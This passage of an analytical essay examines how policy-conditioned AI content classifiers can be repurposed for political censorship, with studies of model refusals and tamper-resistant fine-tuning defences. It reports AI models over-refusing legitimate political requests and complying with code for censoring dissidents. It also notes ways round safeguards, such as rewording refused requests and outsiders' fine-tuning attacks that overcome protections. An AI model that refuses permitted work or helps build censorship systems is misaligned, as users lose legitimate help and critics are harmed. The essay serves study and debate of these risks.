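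Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, a page about CoPE's successor that was last updated in May 2026, gives different scores for the original model. On a relabelled test, the original did worse on hate speech, toxic speech and harassment, but better on sexual content and self-harm. Its F1 for hate speech was 0.81, against 0.87 for the successor and 0.91 for GPT-5.4. Averaged over seven harm areas, the successor scored 0.81, the original 0.80 and GPT-5.4 0.78. So the small models are still competitive overall, but CoPE's earlier lead on hate speech depended partly on who labelled the test and how.

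The new version can read about 256,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, up from about 8,000, so an operator can supply a very long policy. It also tends to return higher confidence scores, and Zentropi warns customers that thresholds set for the old model will not carry over. An operator who switched to the new model but left the threshold at 0.95 could unintentionally start removing different posts.

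Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B-MM* now applies the same approach to images and video, and *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests image classifiers on policy definitions not seen in training. Such a classifier could therefore flag a photo of empty oxygen cylinders under a newly written rule before anyone had added the photo to a hash list.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two larger policy-conditioned classifiers. Like CoPE, they take the policy as input at the time of use, but they write out their reasoning before giving a conclusion. The larger version has 117 billion parameters and fits on one H100, a data-centre chip, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. The models follow the design of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements.

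In one test, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model labelled the text correctly under all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got 46.3% right and the smaller one 43.6%, against 43.2% for the much larger gpt-5-thinking and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI kept for internal use (*Technical Report*, 2025). On this test, small specialised models could match a large general one, but only Safety Reasoner got more than half of the answers right.

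OpenAI says gpt-oss-safeguard can be less accurate than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples, and can be too slow and expensive to run on every post. The company uses small, fast classifiers to select which content the reasoning model examines. Even so, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches.

The model's written reasoning can give auditors a clue to why it flagged a post, but it isn't proof. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was supposed to apply. The operator also decides whether anyone else sees it.

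### What small communities gain

Before such models existed, a small forum could hire moderators, write keyword filters or accept a large company's definition of harm, but now it can write its own definition. OpenAI's examples are a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating and a review site that wants to find fake reviews. Neither is likely to have thousands of labelled examples or the staff to train a classifier.

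A precise policy can also protect speech. Tech Policy Press' *AI is removing bottlenecks to effective content moderation at scale* describes a policy for CoPE that flags requests to alter existing photos of real people but not requests for new pictures of fictional characters. A keyword filter would struggle to separate the two. Communities could also write an exception for news reports or for complaints about officials, which they couldn't do with a model whose categories someone else had fixed.

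Communities without policy experts can start from shared policies. ROOST hosts "policy packs", including one on terrorist content from the Christchurch Call Foundation. In March 2026, OpenAI contributed a set of rules for protecting teenagers, which it announced in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

Majumdar and colleagues' tests on Bluesky suggest that the gains are real. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the best model they tested reached an F1 of 0.60 when given the policy text, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. Only 27 of those posts were violations, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Gemma 4, an open-weight model, scored 0.52 and handled about 49 posts with images a minute, or about 70,000 a day, which is plenty for a small community but far too few for Facebook.

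Adding detailed rules and exceptions to the instructions also roughly halved the rate at which the models flagged posts. With only short descriptions of each label, they had flagged far more posts than human reviewers did. Communities that write careful policies should therefore get fewer wrongful removals, at least in English. There is much less evidence for other languages.

### One altered clause

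A small edit can turn a safety policy against critics. In this invented example, a platform bans false claims about building safety and counts a claim as false if published engineering records contradict it. The operator gives the classifier the policy, the relevant records and any official statements.

A user then writes that the works ministry knew about cracked beams in a new school and hid the inspection report. The ministry denies it. No published record contradicts the user, so the correct label under the policy is "no violation". Suppose the operator changes the definition so that a claim is false if the responsible authority has denied it.

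| Post | Original definition | Altered definition |
|---|---|---|
| "You can safely knock down a supporting wall yourself" | Violation | Violation |
| "The ministry hid a report on cracked beams in the school" | No violation | Violation |
| "The ministry says the school is safe" | No violation | No violation |

The ministry has warned people not to remove supporting walls, so the first post breaks both versions of the rule. If the operator's test set is mostly dangerous building advice like this, the classifier will score as well after the edit as before. The new definition mainly affects posts that dispute what the ministry says.

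CoPE avoids judging whether claims are true, but that offers little protection here. Zentropi says that the new version can't label misinformation unless the supplied text defines it, and the altered clause provides that definition. The model only has to compare the post with a denial, which is much easier than finding out whether the beams are cracked. If the ministry later admitted that they were, the label would still have been correct under the policy.

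### How reliably models follow an edited policy

Changing a classifier's written policy doesn't always change its verdicts as intended. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took examples that violated a policy, deleted only the rule they violated, and checked whether a model changed its verdict to "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, did so in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which its developers had built to follow custom policies, did so in only 36%.

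When Li and colleagues reordered the rules without changing their wording, DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 82% to 74%. So an operator can change some verdicts without changing the policy's meaning, and a reader comparing the two versions might not see why the verdicts changed.

Complicated policies are even harder for models to apply. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify which rules in a supplied policy were broken in a conversation between a user and a chatbot. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model found exactly the right set in 38.6% of cases when policies had about 16 independent rules, but in only 2.0% when they included exceptions and conditions and averaged about 29 rules. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, fell from 54.0% to 35.3%.

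These scores understate how well the models would perform in many real uses. Each conversation broke about six rules, and missing any one of them counted as a complete failure, whereas an official looking for criticism needs only one label. When Zhang and colleagues asked about one rule at a time, with the relevant context already organised, gpt-oss-safeguard's score on the harder policies rose from 2.0% to 42.3%, so an operator can avoid much of the problem by asking simpler questions.

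Classifiers' difficulty with exceptions could hurt reporters more than it hurts censors. Content policies often protect satire and news reporting through exceptions, and when Zhang and colleagues introduced exceptions, they became the main source of error for most models. A blunt rule against any post that accuses the ministry avoids this source of error because it has no exceptions.

### Who would notice a new policy

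Anyone who can edit the text the model receives can change its target. This might be a policy writer, an engineer or an outside contractor acting alone. A company can keep a record of old versions and require a second person to approve each edit, but the model works the same way without those precautions.

Companies are also using fewer human reviewers, who must learn about a new rule before they can apply it. *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, a heise online article citing the Financial Times, reports that language models have replaced half of all human review requests at Meta. For some types of content, AI was expected to handle 90% of moderation tasks by the end of 2026. Meta's experts still write the policies, but fewer other people now need to read them, so fewer could object to a new clause or leak it.

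A platform's published rules may differ from the policy text its classifier receives. Majumdar and colleagues could not obtain the rules that Bluesky's human moderators follow, so they combined Bluesky's public guidelines with the published rules of Hive, the company whose software automates some of Bluesky's labels.

Bluesky publishes both its posts and its moderation labels as they appear, which lets outsiders check its decisions. Majumdar and colleagues collected 1.14 billion posts and 11.9 million labels between March and December 2025. They judged that about 35% of a set of 1,000 unlabelled posts that closely resembled labelled ones broke the rules. Researchers could use the same data to look for a sudden rise in labels on posts about a ministry, and compare them with similar posts about private companies. A difference would be good evidence that the target had changed, though it wouldn't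 show whether someone had edited the policy, a list or a threshold. Outsiders can't make that comparison on most large platforms, because the posts disappear and the public records don't include their text.

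## Whose intent does a content classifier serve?

The person who edits a classifier's policy may not work for the company that trained the model, and both may have different aims from the government's. At least six parties have a stake in each label. Suppose the platform that hosts the post about the hospital's oxygen uses a policy-conditioned classifier from an outside developer.

| Party | What they might want | What they control |
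|---|---|---|
| Developer | Labels that match any customer's policy | Training method and terms of use |
| Annotators | Labels that match their reading of the instructions | Training examples |
| Author of the policy | Fewer dangerous health claims | The definition of a violation |
| Operator | No fines and few angry users | The threshold and the action taken |
| Health ministry | No posts about the shortage | Orders, fines and prosecutions |
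| Reporter and readers | The post stays up | An appeal, if the operator offers one |

The policy's author had fake cures in mind and would leave the reporter's post up, as would the operator. Then a new law lets the ministry fine the platform for every false health claim it leaves up, so the operator lowers the classifier's threshold for removal and the system removes the post. The ministry gets the outcome it wants, against the wishes of the reporter and the policy's author, without touching the classifier itself.

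Operators often give in to a state that can punish them, as X did when it stopped resisting most Turkish orders. In the US, platforms had less to fear from officials and turned down many of their requests.

### Three views of the classifier

Some people regard a classifier as a neutral instrument. The best support for this view is a model like CoPE, which a strict forum and a permissive one can each use with its own policy. If the developer built in its own idea of harm, it would impose that idea on every community that used the model. A neutral model also leaves responsibility with whoever wrote the policy.

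Fixed-category classifiers don't fit this description, because someone chose the categories. A model that learned what counts as false from a ministry's denials can't be neutral between the ministry and its critics. Policy-conditioned models come closer, but a general-purpose model used this way may not treat every subject alike. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked four Chinese models to classify requests by how much they would help people organise. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi never refused. Doubao refused 62 of 432 times, and every refusal was on a request about political organising in China, although the test also included comparable non-political requests.

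A second view is that a classifier's labels and categories reflect its makers' values. The researchers who labelled COVID-19 tweets decided that "blames the authorities" was a reason for a government to see a tweet, and a model trained on those labels would reproduce that decision for anyone who used it. This view fits fixed-category models well, since an operator can't change what a category means without retraining. It is less true of policy-conditioned models, because the operator can replace the definition. The maker's nationality is also an unreliable guide to the values built into a model. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian tendencies in language models, found them in every model it tested, and a model's country of origin did not predict them.

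The third view is that a classifier serves whoever controls it at the moment of use. The same benchmark supports this. When the researchers added a simple authoritarian system prompt (instructions the operator supplies before any user's message), the tendencies became much stronger, and only two of 17 models were robust. The benchmark tested general models' answers rather than labels on posts, but a policy-conditioned classifier also relies on supplied instructions to determine what to flag.

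This view fits policy-conditioned models best. The operator of a fixed-category model still controls the threshold and what happens to flagged posts, but has to find a category close to the intended target. An official looking for critics of a minister would get little help from a classifier for drug sales. The view also needs amending because the person in control at the moment of use may be acting under threat, so the classifier can serve a state that has no access to it.

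### Ball and Hackemann's argument

*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) makes a similar case about AI safety methods in general. Sarah Ball is a doctoral researcher in AI safety and Phil Hackemann is a political scientist, and their position paper won an award at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, according to LMU's *The other side of AI safety* (2026).

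They start from a common definition of alignment as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, which doesn't specify whose intentions and values. Alignment methods are "purpose-agnostic", since a technique that makes a chatbot withhold instructions for a bomb can also make it withhold a historical fact or a political opinion. Whoever defines the values therefore determines whether the result protects people or oppresses them. So research on making models obey their rules more reliably also helps censors, even if the researchers only intended to block things like bomb instructions.

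Ball and Hackemann recognise that every form of alignment suppresses or alters some output, so they need a way to tell misuse from ordinary use. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, including freedom of expression and access to information, or if it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors while harming billions of users who cannot see or challenge the decision.

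The human-rights criterion depends on the three-part test, which a court can at least apply. The private-interest criterion is much looser. A company that hides its moderation rules to save money might meet it, although few people would call that censorship. But it also covers a company's owner suppressing criticism without government involvement, which the treaty does not.

The paper compares interventions at three stages. Data filtering removes material before a model learns from it. Post-training adjusts the model afterwards, with human ratings or written principles. Run-time control uses system prompts and separate classifiers while the model is in use.

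| | Data filtering | Post-training | Run-time control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Training pipeline | Model weights | Running system |
| Computing cost | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

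A chatbot that never learned about an event can't describe it unless someone supplies the information later, whereas one with a hostile system prompt still has the knowledge. Controlling a chatbot in a way that takes few resources therefore gives only shallow control. This trade-off matters much less for a content classifier. A censor who wants to remove the oxygen post can write a new policy that makes the model return the right label, without making it forget anything about hospitals. The column of the table that covers the least resource-intensive method is therefore the most relevant to moderation.

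Ball and Hackemann give examples of each kind of control. In 2023 the Chinese authorities blocked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, while the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training. *Financial Times* journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter had checked the finished text. Elon Musk said publicly that he would "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, his company's chatbot. Its tone soon changed, apparently through edits to the system prompt, and some of the edits led it to praise Hitler.

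These examples show that people use safety methods for political control, but most don't involve repurposing a finished safety system. Chinese developers built their chatbots under censorship rules, so the chatbots, like the Russian regulator's Oculus, had political targets from the start, and only the technique came from elsewhere. Grok is closer to repurposing because its owner changed a product already in use.

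The paper also concentrates on governments and the companies that train large models, and says that people who adapt existing models have less money and reach. That is reasonable for chatbots with millions of users, but less convincing for monitoring, where one small agency with a downloaded model can do harm without any users. The developers of the "Qianyue" monitoring assistant appear to have needed only a small version of Llama.

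### China's rules for chatbots

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before release. Pan and Xu report in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that 238 services completed the process in 2024.

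The CAC reportedly requires each provider to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether the model gives "safe" answers. Providers reportedly also need 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. These figures are second-hand (Ball and Hackemann take them from a 2024 article by Lin) and shouldn't be read as the text of the Measures.

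A company that has collected thousands of forbidden political questions for a refusal set of this kind could also use them as labelled data to train a classifier for users' messages. The figures don't show how many companies have done so.

There is better evidence that companies use one filter for several purposes. Pan and Xu quote the CAC's own account of an enforcement campaign from April to July 2025, which reported that companies such as 360 and DeepInsight Technology had improved their language-recognition models to block "politically sensitive and pornographic content" more accurately. Most governments would accept some filtering of pornography, but here the same engineering work also served to block political content, and a regulator was checking on the companies' political filtering.

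### What Chinese models refuse to answer

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models also gave some wrong answers, and one described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese nuclear weapons scientist.

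The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so weak technology is unlikely to explain it. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model in the study that was released before the Measures took effect. That fits with regulation causing the refusals, but Pan and Xu caution that their study can't establish this. Most of the models also date from 2023.

Liu and colleagues tested newer models with a more precise method. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. The table gives the share of English requests that the models explicitly refused.

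| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the same request used Chinese city names, it refused and directed the user to official channels. An earlier study, *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5, which refused questions sensitive in China but answered ones sensitive in France.

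The Chinese models in Liu and colleagues' study also refused 54% of requests to organise people *in support* of a government, compared with 24% of requests merely to express support. Research on Chinese social media has likewise found that censors are more concerned about people acting together than about criticism. But the models also refused 42% of requests to express criticism without organising anyone. Three of them could recognise such criticism as non-mobilising, classifying it correctly 95% of the time when asked.

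The models' behaviour may not match what the state wants either. Chinese censors have often tolerated criticism, which can alert rulers to problems such as a hospital with no oxygen. But a company that fears punishment for one forbidden answer, and expects none for an unnecessary refusal, has a reason to block tolerated criticism along with forbidden content. Liu and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of this incentive from those of training data or ordinary safety training.

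Counting refusals can understate or overstate censorship. In Chinese, the gap between the models' refusal rates for China and for foreign countries was about 20 percentage points instead of 62. But 23% of their Chinese answers to political requests avoided the task without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found very high refusal rates in Russian for the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT, but notes that some apparent refusals only meant that the model didn't recognise the politician.

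American models don't always reflect their makers' stated values when asked for political criticism. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) reports that models refused 34% of requests for critical material, such as flyers and poems, about countries that restrict political speech, compared with 14% for freer countries. The testers used an internet address in Australia, where the restrictive countries' laws don't apply, according to the Oversight Board's *An Export We Don’t Want*. The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* reported that Claude, Llama and DeepSeek accounted for much of the gap, while Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused no flyer requests.

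Anthropic and Meta probably did not set out to protect foreign rulers from flyers. The models may have been cautious because such a flyer could endanger its author. Training data may also be a cause. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found Chinese state media in training data and evidence that it can influence models' answers about China. If that is part of the explanation, a state can affect a foreign model without giving anyone an order.

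### Objections to the dual-use argument

Ball and Hackemann consider the objection that states can censor AI without alignment methods, for example by banning foreign models, as China has done. The other censorship cases support this objection. Turkish prosecutors worked from screenshots, X needed only a list of usernames, and Russia's regulator searched for keywords. But a ban is visible to everyone and deprives the country of a useful product. A filtered chatbot remains available and hides the censorship from users who don't know what is missing.

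Censors would also probably build the tools anyway. Russia's regulator was planning Oculus and MIR before policy-conditioned classifiers were available, and a halt to safety research wouldn't have stopped it. But safety researchers have probably saved censors some work, and how hard a tool is to build affects who can have one. The regulator's staff had to label examples by hand, whereas an agency that starts today can download a model that can already apply a written policy.

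Another objection is that law prevents misuse, at least in democracies. The EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act impose reporting and transparency duties that courts can enforce. Ball and Hackemann reply that these safeguards depend on a strong rule of law and on states' technical ability to check foreign models. In the United States, the First Amendment would probably stop the government from ordering a company to make its model censor, but might protect a company that chose to do so.

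Other critics go further than Ball and Hackemann and would stop alignment research altogether. They take the libertarian view that adults should decide what to read, and note that nobody expects Microsoft to inspect every document written in Word. On this view, ways of getting around a model's refusals protect freedom, as VPNs do in a censored country. Liu and colleagues found that one such method, rewording a refused request, often produced an answer. Ball and Hackemann respond that models without safeguards would help criminals and endanger vulnerable users, and that the danger grows as AI systems act more independently. Instead of ending alignment research, they propose independent audits, common tests for censorship and competition between models.

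The insurance would also be of little use to the reporter, because disguising a story about oxygen well enough to fool a classifier may also hide it from readers. A chatbot user doesn't have this problem, since they can rephrase a question in private.

### Should a model refuse to label dissent?

A traditional classifier returns a score for any input, and a model trained to answer only 0 or 1 has no way to refuse. A general-purpose model can decline in words, so its developer has to decide whether it should.

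The case for refusal is that a model can replace the human reviewers who might have objected to a censor's instructions or leaked them. In *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall weighs the risk that models become tools for bad actors against the harm of refusing too much. A request to "streamline content moderation workflows" could come from an ordinary public office or a repressive one. If models refused everything that might be misused, they would be useless for much legitimate work, and private companies would dictate to elected governments.

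Refusals also don't necessarily favour dissidents. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, found that safety-trained models routinely refuse to help people get around rules, even when the rules are unjust or the authority behind them is illegitimate. Training a model to be more suspicious of political requests might make it refuse reporters as well as censors. It might also refuse researchers who study censorship, because they need models to label the same posts that censors want labelled.

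A model should refuse when its instructions show that the purpose is political censorship, such as a policy that flags insults to the president so that police can find the people who wrote them. This rule would block little legitimate work, but it would stop only careless censors, because a careful one would leave the purpose out of the instructions.

### What developers promise

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to use its models to "analyze or identify specific content to censor on behalf of a government organization". The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. The policy permits content moderation that doesn't serve a prohibited purpose. A ministry that used the models to search for critics would break the rule. The rule is less clear for a platform that lowers its classifier's threshold because it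 fears a ministry's fine, since the platform is nominally moderating for itself.

The ban has caused friction with the US government. Gizmodo, citing Semafor, reported that federal law enforcement agencies felt stifled by an earlier version, which also restricted surveillance. Anthropic could keep its restrictions because it ran the model and the agencies wanted access. But the current policy lets Anthropic agree to different limits with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate, so the public ban may not apply to every contract.

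OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, commits the company not to allow their use for "targeted or scaled exclusion" or for eroding participation in civic processes. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found these prohibitions unchanged.

Within such limits, OpenAI wants its models to follow instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society. Under the October revision, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

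This is an unusually direct answer to whose intent a model serves, and the chain does not include the people whose posts the model judges. The reporter is neither the developer nor the user, and the model receives the oxygen post as material to process. Under the revised document, models should also minimise harm and consider the circumstances of those affected, which gives the reporter some protection but no power to instruct the model.

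### What models did in tests

In March 2026, Hall gave five models 138 scenarios drawn from authoritarian practice, with requests at six levels of difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%.

By contrast, all five models complied almost every time when the request looked like routine programming, even though the surrounding code made its authoritarian purpose plain. GPT-5.4 added a request limit to a system whose stated function was to flag content criticising government officials. Claude Opus 4.6 once refused to improve code for identifying and disrupting dissidents, but Hall describes such refusals as very rare.

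Other language models scored the answers, and Hall had not yet checked a sample against human ratings. All five companies' models may also have changed since March. But scoring errors could not easily explain such a large difference between direct requests and programming tasks. The difference matters because someone building a censorship system would have many small programming tasks to assign.

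Direct requests for a whole censorship system may be less revealing. In one example from *SocialHarmBench* (2025), DeepSeek agreed to design a system modelled on Nazi control of the press. Its plan began with establishing a central authority and then working with the platforms, steps that any censor could think of without a model's help.

The classification task that Liu and colleagues set is closer to a censor's daily work. Three of the four Chinese models never refused to classify a request, even though there were many they would not have helped with. The task was harmless research, so this doesn't prove that the models would do it if told it was for censorship, but a censor could describe the task in the same words.

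### What the model can see

Suppose a model receives the oxygen post and this policy: "Answer 1 if the post says that a public hospital lacks medicine, equipment or staff." A health inspectorate might use the policy to find hospitals that need help, a newspaper to look for stories, a platform to choose posts for fact-checkers, and the ministry to find the reporter. The correct answer is 1 in every case, and neither the post nor the policy specifies the threshold, who will read the results, or what that person will do next.

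Suppose 1,000 organisations use this model to find complaints about hospitals, and 20 of them are censors. If the model could somehow refuse half of the censors and only 5% of the others, it would turn away 10 censors and 49 legitimate users. If the censors then copied a legitimate user's policy word for word, the model could not tell the two groups apart. It would refuse 5% of each, or one censor and the same 49 legitimate users.

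The operator could be required to state a purpose, but the model can't check whether the statement is true. Showing the model more of the system would help in some cases, though Hall's programming tests suggest that models often don't act on information they already have. A company that runs the model for its customers has more information than the model, including who pays for the account and how many posts about one ministry pass through it in a day. If the ministry has downloaded the model and runs it on its own computers, the developer sees none of this.

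## Can design, licences or access controls keep a classifier to its purpose?

A model that receives only a post and a policy has no information about whether its user is a censor or a health inspectorate. Any safeguard against misuse therefore has to come from how the developer trains the model, publishes it, licenses it or controls access to it. Suppose a developer has built a classifier for false health claims and wants to stop anyone from using it to find complaints about the health ministry.

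### Models that resist retraining

The usual way to give an existing model a new task is to fine-tune it, or train it a little further on examples of that task. A government could fine-tune a language model to identify dissidents, a danger described in *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022). The paper proposes "task blocking", which means training a model so that fine-tuning it for a particular harmful task works no better than starting with an untrained model.

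In each round of this method, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for a few steps. The training program measures how much the copy has learned and adjusts the original so that the next attacker will learn less. It also keeps training the original on the wanted task, which would otherwise suffer. To close a loophole, the team let the simulated attacker reverse the model's answers, because a model that always answers a yes-or-no question wrongly is as useful to an attacker as one that always answers correctly.

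Henderson and colleagues tested the method on short professional biographies, aiming for a model that could identify people's professions but was blocked from learning to identify their gender. They replaced all pronouns with "they", because otherwise even an untrained model could learn to identify gender from ten examples. The attacker then tried 50 combinations of fine-tuning settings. However many examples the attacker had, the blocked model learned to identify gender about as poorly as an untrained one, and it could still identify professions. An older method, which removes information about gender without simulating the attack, made no apparent difference.

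This is close to what the health developer wants, since both tasks use the same texts. But the model was BERT-tiny, which is very small by current standards, and the attacker had little data. With enough examples, even an untrained model may learn the harmful task, and task blocking can't prevent that.

Deng, Pang and colleagues applied a similar approach to larger image models in *SOPHON* (2024). In one test they took a model that recognised ten kinds of object and tried to stop anyone from fine-tuning it on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. The table shows accuracy after 5,000 training steps on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%.

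| Starting point | Accuracy on the blocked task |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 62.7% |
| Ordinary trained model, all layers fine-tuned | About 85% |
| Model protected by SOPHON | 10% to 15% |

An attacker would have done better training a model from scratch than starting from the protected one. But the protection also lowered the model's accuracy on its original task from 99.6% to 96.2%, so it made 38 mistakes per thousand images instead of four. A platform that checks millions of posts would notice a similar loss.

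### How the protection held up in outside tests

The people who designed these defences also tested them. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which describes a later defence for large language models, likewise reported in 2024 that its method was the first to withstand the attacks its own team had tried.

Tests by other teams have been much less favourable. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reviewed this research in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When outsiders attacked the models, the best protection lasted only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. These findings mostly concern language models and are not a test of SOPHON.

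Even a model that resists thousands of fine-tuning steps may delay an attacker by only minutes, at a cost of tens of dollars. An attacker can also delete parts of the model, merge it with another or edit its parameters directly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that current safeguards typically fail across this range of methods.

Weak protection may still stop a local official with no technical staff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. It expresses more concern about highly motivated attackers, and a national censorship agency would be one.

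A more basic problem is that the operator of a policy-conditioned classifier can repurpose it without retraining it. Casper and colleagues describe a model that had learned almost nothing about biological threats but could answer questions about them when someone supplied a textbook or scientific paper. A written policy similarly supplies a definition that the classifier lacks. The developer could try to remove the model's ability to recognise complaints about a ministry, but that would also impair its ability to understand ordinary complaints about anything else.

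The developer would also have to foresee the harmful target and collect examples of it. To block detection of criticism of health ministries, the developer would need a large set of posts labelled as such criticism, the same data a censor would need to train a detector. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that gathering such data carries risks. If the protection worked, it would also block legitimate users, such as an inspectorate looking for complaints about hospitals or a researcher studying which complaints disappear.

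### Apple's plan to scan photos

Another approach lets the operator change the target but makes the change visible. An operator that uses hash matching can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its whole list. Adding or removing an entry changes the fingerprint, so outsiders can see when the list changes and check that everyone has the same version, even though they can't read the list from the fingerprint. The operator can also accept only entries that several independent bodies have approved.

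Apple planned to do both in August 2021, when it announced a system for finding known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) among the photos that users upload to its iCloud storage service. Apple (2021) explained the design in *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features*:

1. The phone calculates a hash of each photo before uploading it. The hash is meant to stay the same if someone crops or resizes the photo.
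2. The phone compares the hash with an encrypted list built into its operating system and attaches an encrypted result to the photo. The phone itself can't read the result.
3. Apple's servers can decrypt the matching results only if the account has enough of them. Apple expected to set this number at 30.
4. A second, independent hash checks the matches, and then an Apple employee looks at low-resolution copies. If they show child abuse, Apple disables the account and reports it to a child safety organisation.

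Apple assumed that someone might force a child safety organisation to add other images to its list of known child abuse images. Apple couldn't check the images itself, because US law did not let it possess them. It therefore planned to include a hash only if at least two organisations under different governments had supplied it. Every phone would receive the same list, and users could compare its fingerprint with the one Apple published. An auditor could confirm that the list contained only hashes that met the two-organisation rule.

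The 30-match requirement mainly protected against accidental matches. Apple had found three wrong matches among 100 million photos, but it assumed a much higher rate of one in a million. At that rate, someone with a million photos would have one wrong match on average, and 30 would be practically impossible if the errors were independent. The requirement would also hinder some deliberate misuse. If a ministry managed to add the reporter's photo of empty oxygen cylinders, it would learn nothing about a person who had only that photo. It would have to add dozens of pictures that its critics were likely to own.

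Apple's human reviewers were a further obstacle, because they would check whether a photo showed child abuse, not whether it matched the list. They should therefore reject a picture of oxygen cylinders even if both organisations had listed it.

### Why Apple withdrew the plan

The digital-rights group EFF argued that the plan would open a back door to surveillance and censorship around the world. According to *Crypto in Context*, its security proofs were "largely unquestioned", and critics objected to the system itself. The proofs could show that a phone compared photos only with the list, but not that governments would leave the list limited to child abuse.

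The security blog Educated Guesswork describes the two-country rule as Apple's response to fears that a government would force it to add other content. The rule works against one government acting alone, but it does not prevent two governments from adding the same pictures, for example of a separatist movement both want to suppress. Apple also promised to refuse any request to add other material or to make its reviewers report it, but a company can keep such a promise only while it is willing to defy the governments of countries where it does business.

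In *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), security experts argued that scanning on people's own devices can fail, that criminals can evade it and that others can abuse it. They rejected the claim that scanning on the device was a security feature. Jonathan Mayer and Anunay Kulshrestha, two Princeton researchers who had built a similar system, concluded in a newspaper article that it was dangerous (cited in Kulshrestha, Mayer and Scheffler, 2022).

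Apple dropped the plan in December 2022. In August 2023, Erik Neuenschwander, its director of user privacy and child safety, gave reasons similar to the critics'. He wrote that looking for a single kind of material "opens the door for bulk surveillance" and might make people want to scan encrypted messages as well, according to AppleInsider's *Apple provides detailed reasoning behind abandoning iPhone CSAM detection*.

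By withdrawing the plan, Apple gave up a possible means of removing images of child sexual abuse. Sarah Gardner, head of the child-protection group Heat Initiative, wrote in the email Neuenschwander was answering that the plan had promised to eradicate millions of them (published correspondence with Apple, 2023). Apple also had commercial reasons to abandon the plan, since it sells its products partly on privacy. But it had designed the safeguards and defended them in detail, so its later judgement that the system was too dangerous is strong evidence against relying on them.

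An anti-disinformation list would be harder to protect, because two organisations in different countries can usually agree on whether a picture shows child abuse but may disagree about whether a claim is false. A platform could require fact-checking organisations in two countries to approve each claim on its list, which would stop a ministry from adding the oxygen story by itself. But foreign fact-checkers have little reason to investigate a provincial hospital, so the platform would miss many local falsehoods, including dangerous ones, and respond slowly to the others.

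### Checking what is on a secret list

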